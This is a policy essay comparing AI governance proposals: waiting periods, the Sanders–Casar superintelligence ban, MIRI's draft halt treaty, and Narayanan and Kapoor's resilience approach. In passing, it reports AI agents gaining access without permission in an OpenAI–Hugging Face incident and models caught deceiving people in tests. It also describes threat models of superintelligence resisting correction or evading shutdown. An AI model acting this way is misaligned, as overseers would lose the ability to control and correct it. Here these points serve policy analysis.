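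A 60-day wait before using a new model delays research only briefly, because the company continues its research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In a hypothetical example, the older model makes research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would make it five times as fast. In 60 days with the older model, the company does 240 days' worth of unaided research. With the new model, the same work would have taken 48 days, so the wait delays the company by only 12 days. This delay recurs with each generation of models, so the total can exceed 60 days.

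Lifland used the AI Futures Project's modeling to estimate the effect on earlier milestones. The table also includes the estimate for a compute cap.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
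| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

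The six-week pretraining delay does so little because Anthropic's other research goes on, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates its effect.

A longer wait would delay superintelligence further. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1 days. At that rate, delaying it by a year would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably somewhat more, because each day already had less effect with a 60-day wait than with a 14-day one. An agency with the discretion Amodei describes could impose such a wait.

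The waiting-period estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same family of models, so one mistaken assumption could affect them all. Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he assumed the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might argue a modest improvement didn't count.

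The model also depends on an assumption about when AI will be able to replace human programmers. Its original version extrapolated from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length would be enough. They have since added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue.

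The AI Futures model also assumes that AI's research judgment improves quickly. Researchers with good judgment can often tell when an experiment has improved a test score without making a model more useful. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a variant in which AI's research judgment improves at a sixth of that rate, which moves the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month delay doesn't mean that the 126-day figure is off by as much, because the same assumption affects the runs with and without a wait. But it would change how fast models improve during takeoff, and therefore how much a company loses by using an older one.

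Waiting would also let testers examine each model before it influenced the next. These figures leave out that benefit, which does not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

### Too little, or too convenient for Anthropic?

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan would be too weak even if it succeeded. Lifland expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He thinks Amodei believes a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

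The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but the 14-day wait made him revise this to 85. If six more generations of models led to a loss of control, and each wait stopped all progress, humanity would gain 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate implies that the gain would be smaller.

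Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. Amodei doesn't accept that Anthropic is on that course. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a leading company can draw others toward those choices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them is worth speeding up the field.

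Other critics suspect that the plan serves Anthropic's business. Parekh reported that the company's share price rose about 8% in early trading on news of the November essay, but this is weak evidence about motives, since investors may just have noticed that a 14-day wait costs little. A rule for the whole industry could still help a leading company by making it harder for rivals to catch up. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He replies to the critics that Anthropic has argued for regulation despite accusations of regulatory capture, and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

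The draft federal bill that leaked in October, between the two essays, strengthened the suspicion. It required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have weighed the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and prevented states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, though he praised the provisions on company security and automated AI research. He thought the company was trying to protect itself after the administration had targeted it.

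Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Amodei's November principles differ from the draft on each disputed point. Under the principles, the government would license outside testers and could block a model through an administrative process. Amodei wants existing liability law to remain in force, so complying with the new rules would not by itself protect a company from lawsuits. On state laws, he says a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and let states go further "in most areas", but he does not list the exceptions.

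## The case for a pause or a ban on superintelligence

People who want a pause or a ban on superintelligence think nobody knows how to make it safe, and they doubt that a year or two of extra work would change that. They also think the first failure may be irreversible and that competing companies will not stop by themselves. Amodei, by contrast, thinks developers can build very powerful AI safely if they slow down somewhat.

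### Why supporters want to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They expect such an AI to be misaligned and to have little reason to leave people alive.

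Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this stops working once an AI can overpower humanity and prevent its own correction. The developers' safety methods would have to work on the first attempt with a system more capable than any they had tested. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach if something breaks in flight.

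Someone much less certain of disaster can still favor a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), also from MIRI, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one. It points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But the 10% figure comes from expert opinion, while nuclear engineers have failure data to work from.

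Scher and colleagues consider licensing inadequate because a regulator would have to tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, and they think regulators know no more about how to do this than companies do. They also oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger, arguing that nobody can reliably predict when models will develop dangerous capabilities. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control everyone who ran it as well as everyone who trained new ones.

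Several companies have promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Anthropic made such a promise in 2023, and OpenAI and Meta made similar ones in 2025. The senator's office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. An earlier press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too.

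An example shows why Hassabis might attach that condition. Suppose three companies each believe that their race has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that if one quit, the other two would continue and the risk would fall only to 19%. The company that quit would lose its profits and its influence over the technology while reducing the risk by one percentage point. All three might prefer that everyone stop, yet each might continue. A law binding all three would solve this problem among the companies, but not the same problem between countries.

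### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't act quickly. More than 1,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI that year. None of the leading labs announced such a pause.

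Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. The six-month pause it proposed would end whether or not anyone had learned how to make the next model safe. In an essay in *Time* a week later, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

FLI's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, dropped the fixed period. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and controllably, and with strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

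Under the second condition, the public could reject superintelligence even if every expert agreed it would be harmless. The statement didn't specify who would decide when either condition had been met, or what companies could do in the meantime.

By September 2026 FLI, which had earlier asked companies for a voluntary pause, was asking governments for more specific laws. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), by FLI's president, called on every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. It also called for a halt narrower than the earlier pause, covering the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement.

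### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, combined a ban and a pause in one federal bill, which they announced on September 3, 2026, and introduced on September 23. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) argued that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make the technology more advanced if their leaders admit they are losing control of it. His main example was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

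The permanent ban would cover building and deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The pause would begin at once and cover work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Outside researchers have estimated that training GPT-4 took about twice that many, so the threshold is close to the one in the 2023 letter. But better training methods have weakened the 10²⁵ threshold since 2023, as they weaken any compute threshold.

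The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but those agencies already existed and had their own staff. An AI department would have to hire many of its experts from the industry it was pausing. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

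After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would therefore create a licensing system for AI short of superintelligence, which would be stricter than the MONITOR Act's because it starts before development.

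*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, adds that the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as the ability to evade shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An advisory board of experts would assist the agency. People who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means the forced dissolution of a company.

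The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on either. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up if the US paused. Sanders told the Associated Press that the US and China could reach an agreement as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), though both leaders kept large arsenals while they negotiated.

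Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group concerned about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### Does the ban already cover existing AI?

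On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The sponsors' summary from that day defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This is close to the usual definition of AGI, so the proposed law would forbid Astra if Brockman was right.

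The text introduced three weeks later is narrower, because a system must now do better than humans in most domains or tasks. Whether a system meets that standard depends on both the humans it is compared with and the tasks chosen. Current models beat the average adult at translation, most written exams and nearly all programming problems, but they beat the best specialist in each field much less often. A current model might look superintelligent on a list of a thousand exam questions, but might not on a list of projects that take a skilled team several months.

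An agency could settle such questions with a fixed set of tests. Without those tests, a company couldn't be sure whether its next model was legal, and US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

Current models probably don't meet the second part of the definition, the ability to disempower humanity. Sanders quotes Ajeya Cotra, an independent investigator, who said the OpenAI incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Even by that estimate, the agents fell short. Nobody could test the ability directly, so prosecutors would have to infer it from smaller experiments, and the company's lawyers would dispute the inference.

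The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with such traits, according to Roll Call, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to watch for. If Casar is right, the ban could cover products already on sale, since researchers have caught many models deceiving people in tests. Reason's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection and argues that AI already in use has the forbidden traits by the sponsors' own account.

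The sponsors could avoid the problem with a stricter definition. Scher and colleagues, for instance, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which no current model is. But a test could confirm that a system met this definition only after someone had built it, when it might be too late. An effective ban has to stop developers before then, and stopping them earlier also forbids more AI systems that would be useful.

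### The data center moratorium

In March 2026, Sanders announced his Data Center Moratorium Act with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would halt construction of AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones, including projects already under way. Companies could still train models in the data centers they had.

The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its power supply, but it leaves that phrase undefined. It would also cover any site of more than 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, even if nobody can show that the site runs AI. This second test would apply to large sites whose owners deny using them for AI, and probably also to some of the government's own scientific supercomputers.

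Twenty megawatts is small for a frontier company. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so a 20-megawatt site could run about 13,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, they would finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks.

Congress would have to pass laws with three kinds of safeguards before construction could resume:

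- The federal government would review and approve AI products before release, to make sure that they were safe and effective and didn't threaten "the future of humanity".
- Workers would share in the economic gains, and policies would prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers would not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, would receive no subsidies and would create union jobs. Affected communities could reject them.

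One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Only the first condition is about safety, and a pause that depends on preventing job losses could continue long after researchers had solved alignment. In practice, the conditions would not be binding for long, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

ControlAI wants superintelligence prohibited, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a domestic ban on new data centers. It argues that the ban would restrict only one ingredient of superintelligence, that companies could build abroad or find better algorithms, and that Chinese companies would carry on. It calls the measure "unilateral disarmament". The bill does try to prevent companies from moving abroad, by forbidding exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. That would hurt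 countries that depend on American chips, including allies, but it wouldn't stop China from using chips it already has or makes itself.

### A draft treaty to halt development

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is meant to cover the whole world. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, even a halt by both countries would fail within a couple of years because another country would catch up.

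The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower limit in their book, about eight of the best chips of 2024.

The table shows how the limits on chips and on training fit together, again assuming that each H100 averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

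| Training compute (operations) | Time on 16 chips | Time on 10,000 chips | Rule that starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 42 minutes | Approval and monitoring, in the draft treaty |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 3 days | Prohibition, in the draft treaty |
| 10²⁵ | 50 years | 4 weeks | Temporary pause, in the Sanders–Casar bill |
| 10²⁶ | 500 years | 41 weeks | Transparency duties, in California's current law |

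Someone with 16 hidden chips could complete a training run that should have been monitored, but would need five years to reach the prohibited level. The prohibition would affect far more companies than the leading ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its maker could keep using it but could not train another model with that much computation.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips. Governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, data on electricity use, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. They would also track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, to check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices built into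 chips could later do some of this monitoring. They reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

The agreement would restrict research too, and the authors acknowledge that this is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, reaching the capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take

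10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ operations after *n* years.

After a little more than four years, the figure would be 10²², the level at which monitoring begins. Eventually ordinary computers would be enough, and governments would have to monitor those too. A single discovery could make this happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, according to the same research.

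For this reason the agreement would forbid research that makes general AI models more capable or makes violations harder to detect, but allow specialized AI, such as the software in self-driving cars. The authors think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list.

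Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Those that joined could receive security guarantees and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means at their disposal" to stop it, which could include sabotage and military force. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that governments should be willing to destroy a forbidden data center.

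The halt could last for decades. The authors leave open the conditions for ending it, but suggest a track record of several years in solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

They acknowledge that under their proposal the world would give up some of the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also concede that inspections could expose secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers, but they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny because it could put superintelligence in the hands of a few people.

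They also admit that the agreement might fail. It leaves the chips in existence, so a country that broke it might build a superintelligence before others could react. Dismantling the chips and the factories would give everyone else perhaps a decade of warning, but the authors chose the milder version so that people could keep using current AI. In 2025 they thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that there was no political will to do so. By their reasoning about algorithms, the same compute limit becomes less protective every year that governments wait.

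### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project wants to reach superintelligence eventually, but slowly. Its *AI 2040* describes a future in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Companies in several countries would continue to build more capable models under a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The economy would still grow extremely fast during those years, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

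Lifland calls an agreement like MIRI's Plan S, and he would accept either it or Plan A. The plans differ in how researchers could learn to make superintelligence safe. Under Plan A, they could study each new generation of models before anyone built the next. Under Plan S, they could study only models at roughly today's level, which may not show the faults that matter most. But Plan A keeps very capable models and large data centers running, so a government that broke the deal would start much closer to superintelligence than under Plan S.

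Lifland wants the United States to pause before it has any deal, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations then failed, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing to China and trying to slow China down too.

The opening pause is therefore less risky than a permanent one, because the United States can still resume development. The threat to resume may also give China a reason to agree, as long as China is behind. But China could prolong the talks while its companies caught up, and American officials would have no clear way to tell whether it was negotiating in good faith. The longer they waited to be sure, the less of the American lead would remain for a slow and careful Plan B.

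### What polls say

Polls can show whether voters would support a pause or a ban, but not how dangerous AI is. Their results depend heavily on the wording. In April 2023 YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked respondents whether they supported or opposed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69% supported it and 13% opposed it. Mentioning the signatories first encourages people to agree with them. That spring, the research group Rethink Priorities asked a differently worded question and estimated support at 51% and opposition at 25%.

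FLI's own survey of 2,000 US adults, published with its 2025 statement, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines two groups who might vote differently on a bill. People who want proof of safety first could accept a strict license, while those who answered "never" want a permanent ban. Respondents did not have to say what they would give up, such as earlier access to a medical treatment or a technological lead over China.

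Support for a halt to data centers may have little to do with superintelligence. In a 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, as Cappelletti reported. Many of them might back Sanders's moratorium to protect their water supply or electricity bills, and might drop their support if new data centers came with their own clean power plants.

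## The case against both: treat AI as a technology to adapt to

Licenses and pauses are both meant to control AI by restricting the companies that build it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate instead on how people use AI and on what it could damage. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough.

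### Why a new capability takes decades to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products companies make with it and the spread of those products through society, which they call diffusion. Diffusion may require companies to reorganize and legislatures to change laws. They argue that because most benefits and harms come from use, rapid invention doesn't imply rapid effects.

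Electricity is their main example. Factory owners gained little when they first installed electric motors. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's effect was hardly visible in the productivity statistics.

AI developers face further delays wherever errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because their makers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road until the earlier ones had done well. Professionals also know a great deal that nobody has written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Other knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and society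 limits how fast those can go.

About 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. This seems to count against the claim that AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more and that counting users ignores how much they use the product. Their reply weakens the comparison but doesn't show that people are adopting AI slowly.

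### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence generally expect a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever anyone does, so they want developers to align it first. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep capable systems from gaining that power, by denying them the money, passwords and authority they would need to do great harm.

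They point out that modern humans have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI. They expect AI alone to be far ahead in only a few real-world tasks. Chess is an exception, because a human partner adds almost nothing to a chess program.

Engineers also have many ways to restrict a capable AI agent. They can give it access only to the files it needs, stop it automatically when it crosses a preset limit, make its actions reversible, and have a simpler, more reliable system monitor it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a lecture from July, compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but controls the machine.

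They expect organizations to withhold power from AI systems that haven't proved reliable. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop after being told to fetch some quickly, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a company. In the July lecture, Narayanan added that a future in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI was aligned.

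This argument applies to the power people choose to give AI systems, but it is much weaker for systems that gain access without permission, as AI agents did in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

### Resilience instead of control at the source

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, as an alternative to licenses and pauses. Building resilience means preparing defenses before anyone knows exactly which harm will come.

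Most of these defenses would be at points an attacker has to pass through or wants to reach. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a criminal, but a mail filter can detect that thousands of people have received the same suspicious link. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook.

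Resilience also requires that many people be able to respond. If most software relied on one company's model, a flaw in that model could expose all of it, as when computer worms spread through Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor competition, several regulators instead of one, and wide access to capable models, including open-weight ones.

They want governments to gather evidence by requiring developers to disclose information and report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and paying for research on how criminals actually use AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

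Finally, they prefer policies that would do no harm if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong, such as better hospital security. Releasing open-weight models doesn't meet this standard, since they concede it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to promote such releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes a licensing law even as a precaution, because limiting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power and so worsen the dangers the paper treats as more likely. It also argues that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify such a law, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

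The two authors developed this last point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). An intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it

- restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm,
- burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or
- bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

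The MONITOR Act's approval requirement has the first two features but not the third, since Congress would have passed it. The order that took Claude Fable 5 away from the public in June arguably had all three. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

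They do accept a good deal of regulation. They credit the threat of losing a license with making self-driving car companies more careful, and note that Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its license. Car and aircraft regulators have accident records to judge by. The legal journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

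### What resilience would mean for a cyberattack

A licensing agency could refuse to approve a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would delay such attacks by only a few months, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. The criminals could also split an attack into requests that each look harmless, such as finding the names of employees and writing a friendly email.

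A resilience policy would start with the software the hospitals use. Its makers can search for flaws with the same AI the criminals use, and they have better access to the code. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, are a precedent. They find flaws on a scale no person can match and anyone can download them for free, yet they have become a core tool of defense.

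Hospitals would also need help that the market doesn't provide. The government would pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals, schools, power grids and small public agencies. It would support rewards for people who report security flaws, including flaws outside tech companies' products, and pass on warnings quickly. Each hospital would filter its email and limit what every account can reach, so a stolen password would open only a small part of the network.

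Suppose that after a software maker publishes a fix, criminals need 30 days to work out the flaw and exploit it, while a hospital needs 20 days to install the fix. The hospital is protected 10 days before the criminals can attack. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 19 days. The software maker can't close that gap by finding flaws faster, and each new fix gives the criminals another flaw to study. The hospital has to install fixes faster or limit the damage an intruder can do in the meantime.

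Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect adapting to AI to go smoothly. They say AI might temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the first internet worms did, and that restricting access to the most advanced models may help in the short run. They also see some value in voluntary testing before release, if it gives defenders time to prepare.

Attacks did increase that fall. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency also saw a marked increase from September but judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). That judgment supports the resilience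 agenda as a plan, but it also means that many organizations had not carried it out.

### Which expectations have held

In July 2026 Narayanan said the evidence so far was very consistent with the framework, and that he expected it to hold unless something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) took a more urgent tone. It announced a research organization called STABL and said that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". It described resilience as the most neglected defense and one that must become central.

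Their expectation of slow economic effects has held. US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026), an ordinary increase. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. He attributes part of the delay to unreliable AI agents. His team found that across models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

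Programmers have adopted AI much faster, but Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly, the rest would still take two-thirds of the original time, so an engineer would work at most 1.5 times as fast. This limit holds only as long as AI can't do the rest of the job.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because such events are partly random and people already predict them about as well as possible. This prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions about many subjects. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The tie could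 mean that both have reached the same limit, or that AI is about to move ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already nearly as persuasive as possible looks wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But Narayanan and Kapoor's formal prediction covered only persuading people to act against their own interests, and they had already said that gifts to charity don't test this.

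They also expected AI to take over AI research gradually. That expectation is now in doubt. Amodei thinks AI's help in building new models has already made progress much faster, and Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kapoor and colleagues reply with an experiment in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

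One of Narayanan's newer claims failed within months. In July he said language models seemed "nowhere close" to the Eureka moments of great scientists, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. Narayanan can still point out that he expected AI to be strongest where people can check its answers, as anyone can with a proof.

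None of these results about capabilities refutes the main thesis, which concerns how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they told readers who were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 not to adopt their view for that reason alone. Rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks would count against the thesis much more directly.

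### Growth and the rivalry with China

The US government and many technology investors have other reasons for opposing strict rules. They expect AI to bring economic growth and military strength, and they fear that regulation would let China take the lead. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group, Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation.

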